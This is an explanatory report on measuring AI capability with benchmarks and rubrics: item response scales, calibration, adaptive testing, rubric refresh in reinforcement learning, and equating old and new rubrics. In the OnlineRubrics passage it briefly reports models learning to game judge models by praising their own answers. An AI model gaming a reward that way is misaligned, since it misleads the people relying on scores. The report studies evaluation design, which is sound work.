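A benchmark can differ in difficulty for two equally capable systems if only one trained on its tasks, or if evaluators ran the systems differently. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but many of the other scores come from outside sources whose scaffolds vary.

Ability estimates can depend heavily on test conditions. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) combined MMLU results from two public sources, one recording the probability a model gave to the right answer and the other recording only whether its answer was right. The estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two. They therefore define ability as performance on a given benchmark under a given protocol, and warn against reading it as general intelligence.

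Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers tune their systems to well-known benchmarks. They compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates from benchmarks that none of them had reported. Estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the test relied on about ten benchmarks in each group and couldn't have detected a leak that raised scores equally in both.

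Another problem is that the formula assumes scores can range from 0% to 100%. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, and with a slope of 1 the formula places it only 2.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Further improvement has no effect on the score. At the other end, a system that guesses on four-option questions scores 25%, which the formula places only 1.1 units below the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Other benchmarks in the pool can compensate if the system's scores on them are in the middle of the range.

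### Overlap between benchmarks

New benchmarks have the weakest links because almost every system does badly on them at first. Suppose systems with capabilities of 2 and 2.5 get 2 and 3 questions right out of 100 on a new benchmark. The curve through these two scores puts the benchmark's difficulty at 6.7. If the better system had got 5 right instead of 3, the estimate would be 4.1. Two more correct answers would lower the estimate by 2.6 units, or nearly five years of progress at the reported rate.

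Ho and colleagues warn that their scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimates should improve once some systems score near the middle of the range on those benchmarks. Until then, the distance between today's systems and the hardest benchmarks does not reliably measure how much progress remains.

The overall trend is much less sensitive to individual links. Ho and colleagues estimated the growth rate 100 times, each time leaving out a random set of benchmarks. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Including sparse data from before 2023 had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 0.42.

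Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested whether a larger pool of benchmarks helps. They collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, covering only 10.3% of the possible pairs. They then fitted a similar scale twice to the same systems, once with ten well-known benchmarks and once with the whole pool, and compared each ranking with results on held-out benchmarks. Among systems with at least three scores on the ten benchmarks, the average rank correlation rose from 0.80 with the ten to 0.84 with the whole pool. Extra overlap therefore helps modestly, even when the scores come from many sources.

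A large pool also contains near-duplicates. In Ho and colleagues' method, splitting a benchmark in half doubles its influence without adding any data. Lin and Lin reduce this effect by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. When they added full copies of existing benchmarks, systems moved by an average of 0.63 places in the ranking under their weights, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. The weighting did not noticeably improve predictions for held-out benchmarks, so its main benefit is to make a ranking depend less on how many similar tests people publish.

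Splitting weight among near-identical benchmarks can underweight a skill when developers report only some of their scores. If four such benchmarks share one unit of weight and a developer reports a score on only one, the skill gets a quarter of its intended weight for that system. Lin and Lin correct this by calculating the weights separately for each system, from the benchmarks on which it has scores.

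### Equal steps and equal gains

A one-unit increase on the scale has a definite meaning only in terms of the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. Benchmark scores can't show whether every one-unit increase is the same gain in capability.

If we apply the same increasing function to every capability and redraw the benchmark curves to match, every predicted score stays the same. In a fit that includes older data, Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is the larger one, although they note that many people found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. If we convert each capability C to 1 − exp(−C), the first jump becomes 0.17 and the second 0.12. Both versions predict the same scores, so we can't tell from the data which jump was bigger.

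The choice of curve can also change the size of steps on the ability scale. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data equally well. Going from 95% to 98% is about as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 73% on the logistic curve, but only about an eighth as large on the straight line. Overlapping benchmarks reduce this problem, because a system near the ceiling of one is often in the middle of another. But the newest systems may have few benchmarks that are hard enough.

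One remedy is to relate the scale to an outside measure. Ho and colleagues found that capability on the scale predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon well (R² = 0.85), so each step can be interpreted approximately in hours of human work. This interpretation applies mainly to software tasks and inherits the uncertainty of the time horizon.

These doubts apply much more to claims that progress is steady or accelerating than to claims about which model ranks higher. For example, GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 under any increasing conversion.

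### How many systems a calibration needs

Ho and colleagues worked with average scores partly because results for individual questions are often unavailable. A rubric team needs those results from many systems to estimate the difficulty of each criterion. The table gives approximate standard errors for a criterion with a true difficulty of 0 and a true discrimination of 1. It assumes that the systems' abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and are already known, so real errors would be larger.

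| Systems in the calibration | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 65 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Data from 12 systems can hardly distinguish a useless criterion from a very good one. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a conventional minimum of 200 test-takers for stable two-parameter estimates. With only 15 models, its own two-parameter fit did not converge and produced abilities from −15.9 to 11.1. A simpler fit without separate discriminations converged and kept the models in their original order.

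Running the same model repeatedly doesn't add test-takers, but Takayama and Shimizu get more information from each model on multiple-choice questions by recording the probability it gives to the right answer. Many providers don't release these probabilities, though, and there is no simple equivalent for a system that reasons before answering.

The broadest study of these problems is by Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took realistic item properties and capability distributions from six benchmarks and simulated results under 18,000 conditions. Because they had chosen the true values themselves, they could check how well four estimation tools recovered them:

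- marginal maximum likelihood, a standard method in educational testing that averages over an assumed distribution of ability
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values
- variational inference, a faster approximation to such methods
- a neural network designed for item response models

The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. A team with too few models therefore can't solve that problem by switching to faster software.

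Clustered abilities are a problem because they leave gaps, and criteria whose difficulties fall in a gap can produce the same results even when those difficulties differ. Suppose a calibration uses six weak systems at ability −2 and six strong ones at 2. Two criteria, both with a discrimination of 2, have difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5. For each criterion, there is a 72% chance that all the strong systems pass and all the weak ones fail, so about half the time the two criteria will have identical results. Yet a later system at ability 0 would pass the first 73% of the time and the second only 27%.

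A long leaderboard can contain far fewer distinct systems than it appears to. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 open models, but only 869 were distinct, and they covered just 50 combinations of model family and size. Difficulty estimates from two random halves of the group had a correlation of 0.99, which is excellent evidence that the estimates are stable for models of these kinds. But because both halves probably contained close relatives of the same models, it isn't evidence that the difficulties would hold for a new family trained in a different way.

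Small calibrations can look stable for a similar reason. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from 12 models, then repeated the estimation with each model left out in turn. The correlation with the original estimates never fell below 0.9. But each repeat used 11 of the original 12 models, so high agreement was likely. The result shows that no single model dominated the estimates. A better test of stability would compare the original estimates with estimates from 12 other models.

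### Adaptive testing

Once a bank of items has reliable difficulties and discriminations, an evaluator doesn't have to run all of them. An adaptive test chooses items to suit each system:

1. Start from a provisional ability and choose the item with the most information at that level.
2. Run the item and update the ability estimate.
3. Choose the unused item with the most information at the new estimate.
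4. Stop after a set number of items, or when the standard error is small enough.

A system that passes gets harder items and one that fails gets easier ones, so two systems may have few items in common. The evaluator therefore has to compare their estimated abilities instead of the share of items they passed.

Hofmann and colleagues call their version Fluid Benchmarking. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 language models, then used the items to follow six other models through training. As a test of validity, they checked how closely a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measured the same skill. They also measured how much scores fluctuated from one saved version of a model to the next:

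| Method | Average rank error, 10 items | Average rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, share correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 |

Most of the improvement in rank error comes from estimating ability, while adaptive selection makes the scores much more stable. With 500 items, the methods have similar rank error, so adaptive testing is mainly a way to save money when an evaluator can afford only a few items.

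The method also largely avoided mislabeled questions, because such questions tend to have low discrimination. A test of 100 random MMLU items included 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive test. Frontier evaluations may benefit less. In SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks that a strong system failed were faulty, and an adaptive test for strong systems would draw from the same difficult group.

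Krumdick and colleagues tested the approach on a much wider range of tasks. Their dataset, WILD, has the results of 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each trial, they calibrated the items on 55 models and predicted how the other ten would perform on tasks those ten had not attempted. The average error across 112 such tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 adaptively chosen items and below 6 after 128.

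A long reasoning problem can use 60 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a short factual question. When Krumdick and colleagues also took each item's token use into account, they reached the 7-point error with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

These results strongly support using adaptive testing as a cheap initial evaluation of a new system. They provide less evidence about how well it would work on the next generation of models, because each trial drew its ten test models at random from the same collection as the 55 calibration models. The main analysis also excluded reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the findings apply to them too.

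Adaptive selection can also magnify calibration errors. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* notes that a selection rule based on point estimates ignores their uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 criteria all have a true discrimination of 1, and a team estimates each one's discrimination from 12 systems with a standard error of 0.76. The highest estimates will be above 3 by chance, and a rule that favors high discrimination will select those criteria.

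Rubrics further limit adaptive selection because their criteria are grouped by task. Producing a response is usually the expensive step, and a judge can then apply all of the task's criteria cheaply. A team would therefore choose whole tasks adaptively, and a benchmark like GDP.xlsx has far fewer tasks than criteria to choose from.

### When the bank has no hard items

Adaptive selection can only choose from the items already in the bank. If every item is far too easy for a new system, as many were for the strongest models Zhou and colleagues tested, even the best selection gives an imprecise estimate of the system's ability.

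Even a bank with hard items may lack useful information about how hard they are. If no system in the calibration passed an item, the data show only that it was too hard for all of them. Hofmann and colleagues explain that all such items effectively get the same maximum difficulty. A system better than any in the calibration quickly reaches these items, and the test can't distinguish a slightly harder one from a nearly impossible one. The researchers recommend recalibrating regularly with results from new systems. Recalibration can sort the previously unsolved items by difficulty once some systems pass them, but if the new systems pass everything, someone has to write new items.

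### Trends and single scores

A common scale is most useful for long-run trends, because errors on individual benchmarks partly cancel out across many systems. It also lets researchers compare systems from different years that share no benchmark. The finding of rapid growth since 2023 still holds when the set of benchmarks changes.

Changes in the rate of growth are harder to establish. Ho and colleagues found that growth nearly doubled starting in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they applied the same detection method to simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate. Forecasts need similar caution, since a trend fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived.

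The scale is much less informative about one system's score on one rubric. A typical error of 10 percentage points equals two criteria out of 20, the same as the gap between the systems that scored 18 and 20 in the opening case. A capability estimate from other benchmarks therefore can't show which of those systems is better at reading workbooks.

Estimating ability from the rubric's own criteria may seem more promising. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that estimated abilities still differed among models that scored above 95% on safety benchmarks. This is possible because two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities if the items they fail differ in discrimination, as *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, explains.

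Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, all with a difficulty of 0. Ten have a discrimination of 2 and ten have 0.5. Two systems each score 19 out of 20. The one that missed a low-discrimination criterion gets an ability estimate of 4.4, while the one that missed a high-discrimination criterion gets 1.8, because a very able system should almost never miss one of those. The standard errors are 2.1 and 0.8, so the gap could easily be due to chance. It also depends on discriminations that a team with a dozen systems can't estimate well.

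## Rewriting criteria as systems improve

A rubric needs new criteria once experts can tell apart responses that all get full marks. Rubric refresh means replacing or adding criteria for this reason. The most detailed refresh methods come from training AI models, where a rubric can become outdated within days.

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models on open-ended work. The model writes a group of responses to one request, a judge model scores them against a rubric, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the version most of these studies use, a response's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so only differences within the group affect what the model learns. A criterion on which every response gets full marks has no effect.

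### How RARE replaces a criterion

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write video scripts from short creative requests. GPT-5.4 first wrote a rubric of three to eight criteria for each request. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The model writes eight scripts for a request, and a judge model scores each script on every criterion.
2. The software finds any criteria on which all eight scripts got full marks.
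3. GPT-5.4 looks for differences in quality that the other criteria miss, and writes replacements for up to three of the saturated criteria.
4. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the replacements. All other criteria and scores stay as they were.
5. The combined scores train the model, and the revised rubric applies the next time the request comes up.

Each replacement has the same maximum score as the criterion it replaces, so the weights don't change. A criterion on which every script scores zero also doesn't separate the scripts, but it stays because it may describe something the model hasn't learned yet.

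In one example, all eight scripts about a ghost contained everything requested. The replacement criterion tested whether the story explained its events. A script whose ending explained the earlier clues kept full marks. Another got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues compared replacements that penalize an observed flaw, replacements that reward a desired quality, and a mixture. They tested the trained models on 596 new requests, using 12 criteria that never changed:

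| Rubric used in training | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No rubric training | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 71.98 |
| Fixed rubric for each type of video | 72.81 |
| RARE, penalizing flaws | 75.80 |
| RARE, mixture | 74.63 |
| RARE, rewarding qualities | 73.96 |

The best version gained 3.82 points over fixed rubrics of the same kind, less than half of the 8.32 points those rubrics added to the original model. Its lead over the better fixed rubric was 2.99 points.

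GPT-5.4 wrote the replacements and also gave the final scores, so some of the gain could reflect its own preferences. But Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the RARE scripts, as did a panel of five doctoral students in computer science, who compared 60 pairs without knowing which script was which. A majority of the students chose the RARE script in 38 pairs and the other script in 13. The gains were smaller on two general writing benchmarks, from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 on one and from 4.15 to 4.26 out of 5 on the other.

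### When a criterion only looks saturated

In 78% of RARE's 3,336 revisions, the new criteria gave different scores to scripts that had tied on the old ones. Some replacements later saturated too. Of 846 that came up again unchanged in the second pass through the training data, 24.5% gave full marks to all eight new scripts.

The retired criteria were also more useful than they had seemed. Tian and colleagues had the model write new scripts for 940 of the revised cases, then scored them on both the old and the new criteria. At the end of the first pass, at least one script fell short on the retired criteria in 44% of cases and on the replacements in 53%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 34% and 43%. The replacements exposed differences in more cases, but only by about 9 percentage points.

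Chance explains much of this. If a model meets a criterion 90% of the time, all eight scripts will meet it in 43% of groups. Retiring such a criterion early does little harm in training, because the next batch of scripts is easy to produce. It does more harm in evaluation. If each of 12 systems has a 95% chance of meeting a criterion, all 12 will pass on a single attempt 54% of the time, so one such result isn't enough to justify retiring it.

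Responses can also tie because they are nearly the same. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a method that alternates between training the model and training its rubric writer on a fixed schedule. Groups of responses with identical scores made up 27% to 32% of all groups for the first 800 steps, then 44% at step 1,000. Their alternative measures how much the tied responses differ in wording and meaning, and treats the rubric as the problem only if they differ enough. In an evaluation, experts should make this check, because two responses can have no sentence in common and still be equally good.

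### Adding criteria instead of replacing them

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that keeps every original criterion and adds new ones during training. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of responses, with one response in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version. It writes new weighted criteria for any differences the rubric doesn't cover, then removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.

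One reason to add criteria during training is that models pick up tricks nobody anticipated. Some praise their own answers with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which can persuade a judge that the advice is relevant. OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics alone.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They treat true quality as a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, including some missing from the rubric. They prove that the error in the training signal can't exceed a limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding one of those criteria to the rubric lowers the limit. But the proof assumes that the new criterion is part of true quality, which is the hardest thing to establish.

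RLER (reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics) comes from DR Tulu, a project that trains models to do research and write reports. It also keeps the original criteria and adds new ones based on differences between responses. The version that Tian and colleagues built for comparison drops any added criterion on which all eight responses tie, and keeps up to five of the rest, choosing those with the widest spread of scores.

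This version of RLER averaged 70.37, 1.6 points below fixed rubrics. Another rival, MPO, which periodically rewrites a rubric shared by many requests, averaged 71.61, 1.2 points below its fixed counterpart. Refreshing a rubric can therefore make training worse. RLER may have done badly because scores can vary widely over differences that don't matter, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Tian and colleagues had also adapted both methods to script writing, so the results don't show how well RLER works on research reports.

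### What training doesn't need

A training rubric only has to rank the current responses well enough for the model to improve. An evaluation also has to compare this year's systems with last year's. When RARE replaced saturated criteria with ones aimed at flaws, the same scripts went from full marks on the old criteria to an average of 82% on the new ones. This didn't affect training, which uses only score differences within the group. In an evaluation, the change would count as drift, because the scores fell while the scripts stayed the same.

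The developers of these methods measure progress separately from the changing rubric. Tian and colleagues used their 12 fixed criteria, and Rezaei and colleagues used a fixed test set with none of the added criteria. A team refreshing an evaluation has no such independent measure unless it keeps one.

A rubric can be useful for training even if it is poor at judging. In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to answer questions and to write the rubrics for its own answers. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a scoring method ranks better responses first, these rubrics averaged 46.0% with a small judge. A conventional reward model, which gives each response a single score without a rubric, averaged 86.4%. Yet the model trained with the rubrics averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 59.7% for the one trained with the reward model. Good training results are therefore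 not evidence that a method's criteria would give accurate scores in an evaluation.

### The argument for refreshing an evaluation

The case for refresh has four steps:

1. Current systems all meet a criterion, so it no longer separates them.
2. Their responses still differ in quality.
3. A new criterion that separates the systems captures this difference.
4. Scores on the new rubric can therefore take over from the old ones.

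Repeated runs can show whether the systems reliably meet the old criterion. Experts who compare responses without the rubric can show whether quality still differs. Comparing scores over time requires scoring some systems with both the old and new versions. The weakest step is assuming that a criterion that separates the systems also measures the difference in quality.

In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any response that mentions limewater turning milky. One of two responses adds "This reaction is specific to CO2", which Rezaei and colleagues present as a desirable feature that a fixed rubric would overlook. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a new criterion based on this remark would separate the two responses by rewarding a mistake.

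A new rubric can separate models more clearly while becoming worse at recognizing correct work. *RubricCraft* (2026) tested rubrics for spreadsheet tasks on three models. Under the benchmark's original pass/fail verdicts, the models' scores were at least 12.5 percentage points apart on 13% of tasks. With a simple model-written rubric, they were that far apart on about 44%. However, most of the larger spread between the models' averages came from debugging tasks on which the rubric put one model far above the other two. The rubric also passed more workbooks that the reference solutions showed to be wrong.

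### Criteria that are easy to check

Selecting criteria for discrimination also changes the kind of criteria a rubric contains. EvoLM rewards its rubric-writing model for widening the gap between the scores that a small judge model (1.7 billion parameters) gives to a better response and a worse one. After training, the share of criteria that were bare labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. The share that named a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%, and the share that stated an explicit constraint from 7.7% to 20.3%. One mathematics rubric put 80% of its weight on a single criterion, which required the answer 144.

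A weak judge can apply such criteria much more reliably than a label such as "clarity", so this is partly an improvement. But a response with the right number and bad reasoning would get most of the marks. In a workbook rubric, the same pressure would favor criteria about exact figures over criteria about whether the explanation helps the client. The scores could then become more reliable but measure less of the construct.

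Li and colleagues also compared EvoLM's rubrics with the physician-written rubrics in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. When a small judge model applied EvoLM's rubrics, it ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the physicians' rubrics 58.4% of the time. With rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote, agreement was 52.5%, and guessing would give 50%. Training for discrimination helped, but the rankings still disagreed with the physicians' rubrics on about four pairs in ten.

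### Filters that assume the answer

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) start with eight sample responses to each request. If more than two of them satisfy a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones. The method then discards any criterion that favors Llama 3 8B over the much stronger GPT-4o, and removes duplicates. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that overlapping criteria don't count several times.

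With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of responses, rose from 55.6% without a rubric to 73.3%. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the request alone lowered its accuracy to 42.9%. Careful filtering matters when a rubric is meant to help a judge pick the better response.

Discarding criteria that favor the weaker model would build the expected ranking into an evaluation's rubric. For example, a filter based on the assumption that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4.1 at everything would remove the criterion about withholding advice, on which GPT-5 does worse. EvoLM relies on a similar assumption, that responses from later in training are better than earlier ones.

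Huang and colleagues, who found the decline in GPT-5, used a safer procedure. A language model proposes adding or dropping a criterion, and the software accepts the change only if it raises the product of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- discrimination: how far the rubric pulls models apart
- reliability: how stable its scores are when the judge repeats them
- transfer: how well it works on topics not used to develop it
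- orthogonality: how little its criteria overlap

Because the numbers are multiplied together, a high value on one can't offset a very low value on another. The rubric grew from 7 criteria to 11, then stopped growing after four rounds without improvement. The procedure also rejected six proposals to drop the criterion about withholding advice.

Huang and colleagues then rescored the original GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 responses with the longer rubric. GPT-5 still scored 2.53 points lower on that criterion, close to the original gap of 2.44, so the change in rubric hadn't created the finding.

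None of the four numbers measures validity, though. A criterion that rewarded long responses could score well on all four, since length differs between systems, is easy to rate consistently, varies on every topic and may overlap little with the other criteria. Huang and colleagues rely on internal checks because people disagree so much about emotional support, but they acknowledge that these checks don't replace a test against human ratings on the same rubric.

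Agreement between judges doesn't show that a rewritten rubric is valid. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) followed a preregistered plan to clarify the parts of rubrics that judges disputed. On SummEval, a collection of graded summaries, the clarifications raised agreement among the judges by 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but did not bring the judges closer to human graders. On HealthBench, the judges' agreement with the majority of physicians fell slightly. Clearer wording can lead judges to share an interpretation that experts wouldn't accept.

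Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that criteria built from a model's own outputs need outside observation or verification to be valid. Criteria taken from the task's requirements or professional standards have a firmer basis, because people can check them against a source that doesn't change with the models.

### Human and model authors

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on who should write criteria. The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. For each request, two expert annotators independently wrote a rubric without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer kept only what both versions supported. Each judge model then chose between the responses, once with a rubric it had written and once with the experts' rubric.

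| Judge model | Accuracy with its own rubric | Accuracy with the experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The gap averaged about 26 points across the seven judges in this comparison. Generating more rubrics or refining them repeatedly did not close it. Five automated methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria those methods produced matched none of the experts'.

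Some model-written criteria reversed the ranking that the experts' criteria produced. One user asked what savings "120000 for 30 year" would produce but gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric gave credit for asking for the rate, but the model's rubric gave credit for a correct calculation, so a response that invented a rate of 3% scored higher than one that asked.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. Newer models may also write better criteria. But a refreshed rubric should catch behavior like that in the savings example, and a model that doesn't notice the missing rate is unlikely to write a criterion about it.

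METR's November 2026 update suggests that the difficulty extends to designing whole evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Designing an evaluation is harder than writing one criterion, so models might still help refresh a rubric. But the trial is evidence against letting a model decide alone what the next version should measure.

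RubricBench's procedure is in tension with the training methods. Zhang and colleagues hid the responses from their experts so that the criteria would describe what the request needed instead of what a particular response happened to contain. But a person who hasn't seen the newest responses may not think of the differences that now matter. Models wrote better rubrics when they saw examples in Shen and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.8% with rubrics based on sample responses and 42.9% with rubrics written without them.

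A team can get both benefits by separating the job of proposing criteria from the job of choosing them. Models or people read recent responses and propose criteria. Experts who don't know which systems would gain from each proposal then decide which ones belong in the rubric.

### How published evaluations have changed

HealthBench is the best-known case of a rubric benchmark with a harder version. OpenAI released it in 2025 with 5,000 health conversations and criteria written by physicians. The release included HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations that leading models handled badly. The best model at the time scored 60% on the full benchmark and 32% on the subset.

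HealthBench Hard gives scores room to rise again without rewriting any criteria. Its conversations and criteria come from the full benchmark, so a team that has kept its verdicts from that benchmark can calculate the hard score for any older system without running it again. Because this preserves comparisons over time, choosing harder tasks is better than rewriting criteria whenever the existing pool has enough hard tasks.

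But choosing tasks that models failed has two side effects. Some tasks look hard only because the models had a bad run, so the same models will tend to do better on them in a second run. Faulty or ambiguous criteria also collect in the hard subset, as faulty tests did among the unsolved tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This is a concern for HealthBench, because agreement among the judges in *Agreement Without Alignment* was only 0.375 on its criteria. A team that selects a hard subset should choose it from one set of runs, report scores from another and have experts review the criteria that most systems fail.

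A hard subset also inherits the gaps in the original rubric. If no criterion rewards a response for noticing that two of a patient's medicines interact, selecting from existing conversations won't add one. Once systems master the subset, physicians will have to write new criteria.

The system in *CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations with AI assistants, looks for patterns in the judge's comments, then revises the scoring guidelines and the plans for the next round of conversations. The six criteria keep their names, but their definitions change over three rounds.

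This makes comparisons over time risky. A 4.5 for "Functional Task Progression" in the first round and a 4.5 in the third come from different conversations and definitions, but look the same on a chart. The revisions also left little room at the top of the scale, since the seven models' overall ratings in the third round ranged from 4.25 to 4.81 out of 5. CoReflect may still be useful for finding weaknesses, where comparison with earlier rounds matters less.

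### A bridge between two rubrics

Suppose a team has a saturated workbook rubric and a harder replacement. The team has kept the outputs of five systems, A to E, on the same tasks, and has one judge score all of them under both rubrics. The last two columns show the old score predicted from each new score, using two different conversions based on systems A and C.

| System | Old rubric | New rubric | Prediction from a straight line | Prediction from a curve |
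|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 32% | 73% | 77% |
| C | 88% | 46% | 88% | 88% |
| D | 95% | 61% | 104% | 94% |
| E | 97% | 74% | 118% | 97% |

The straight line goes through A, the weakest system, and C, the strongest one that still had clear room to improve on the old rubric. Each point on the new rubric then equals 1.08 points on the old one. This works well for B but puts D at 104% and E at 118%, both above the maximum possible score. Linear equating with the averages and standard deviations of all five systems still puts E at 103%.

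The curve keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100% by converting each percentage to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the score and its shortfall from 100%. A straight line through A and C on that scale, converted back to percentages, predicts 94% for D and 97% for E. These predictions are close to the actual scores, so the two rubrics are at least consistent with each other.

Even so, the curve doesn't usefully recover E's improvement. E leads D by 13 points on the new rubric and by 2 on the old one. If each rubric had 300 independent criteria, the 13-point lead would be about 3.4 times its standard error and the 2-point lead about 1.3 times. No conversion can fix this, because the old scale has no room to show how much better E is.

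The team should therefore publish both columns and draw a new trend line from the new scores. The new line starts with five systems instead of one, so readers can see progress from A to E without converting scores. The old line can remain as a record, with a note that D and E are too close to its ceiling to compare.

All five systems rank in the same order under the old and new rubrics. This is weaker evidence that the rubrics measure the same thing than it seems, because stronger systems tend to do better on most tests, and even a poetry rubric might rank them in the same order. A system with uneven abilities would be more informative. If a system that is excellent with spreadsheets but poor at conversation fell from first place to last, the new criteria would probably be rewarding conversation.

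### Rules for a refresh

The first rule is to have experts review new criteria blind. They should see the request and the proposed criterion, but not the systems' names or statistics about which systems meet it. They then say whether a client would care about the criterion. The team can mix in a few decoys, such as a criterion that rewards responses over 500 words. If the experts approve the decoys, the review is too lenient to rely on.

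A second check uses pairs of responses that differ on the new criterion. Suppose experts pick the better response in each of 40 such pairs without seeing the rubric. If they pick the one that meets the criterion in 32 pairs, the criterion probably captures something they value. If they pick it in only 21, the result is close to chance and gives little evidence that they value what the criterion measures, even if the criterion separates the systems well.

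Experts may agree less on strong responses than they did on weak ones. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* provides an example.

A 2026 study found that agreement between clinicians' rankings fell from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43 as AI-written clinical notes improved. It attributes the fall to the notes becoming more alike, not to careless grading. A team should therefore report the spread of scores alongside expert agreement, and shouldn't reject a new criterion just because agreement is lower than before.

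Reference answers need review too. *RubricCraft* used attempts from three model families to revise its rubrics, and disagreements raised doubts about the benchmark's reference workbooks for some tasks. An audit judged the reference wrong on 11 of 19 such tasks. If several unrelated systems fail a new criterion in the same way, the team should check the criterion before attributing the failures to the systems.

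Before switching rubrics, the team should score stored outputs under both versions, as in the five-system example. The comparison is fair only if the original tasks called for what the new criteria reward. If last year's task was to write an answer and a new criterion requires an edited workbook, every old output will fail, whatever the system's ability. The team then has to rerun the old systems on a new task that asks for the workbook.

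Some criteria should stay the same in every version. They should include essential requirements that all current systems meet, because systems can start failing them again. At the end of RARE's training, in about a third of cases, at least one script in eight still fell short on the retired criteria. The team can report these criteria separately, as a check for lost abilities, so that they don't push the main score towards its ceiling. The unchanged criteria should also include some that current systems meet about half the time, because these will be the most useful links to the next version.

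Every published score needs a version number that covers the tasks, the criteria, the scoring rule and the judge. A corrected typo might change version 1.0 to 1.1, while a harder set of criteria should become 2.0 and start a new trend line. The rubric should not change between versions. Proposed criteria can go on a list for the next version, along with the responses that prompted them.

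## Keeping a threshold in place when the rubric changes

A cut score is the score at which a decision changes, such as a pass mark for students or the level at which an AI developer must add safeguards to a model. If a team changes the rubric, for example by making it harder, but keeps the same cut score, it also changes the decisions that depend on that score.

### Setting a cut score

The best-known way to set a cut score is the Angoff method, which the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971:

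1. A panel of experts agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone just good enough to pass.
2. Each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would succeed on each item.
3. Each expert's estimates add up to the total score that the expert expects from the borderline candidate.
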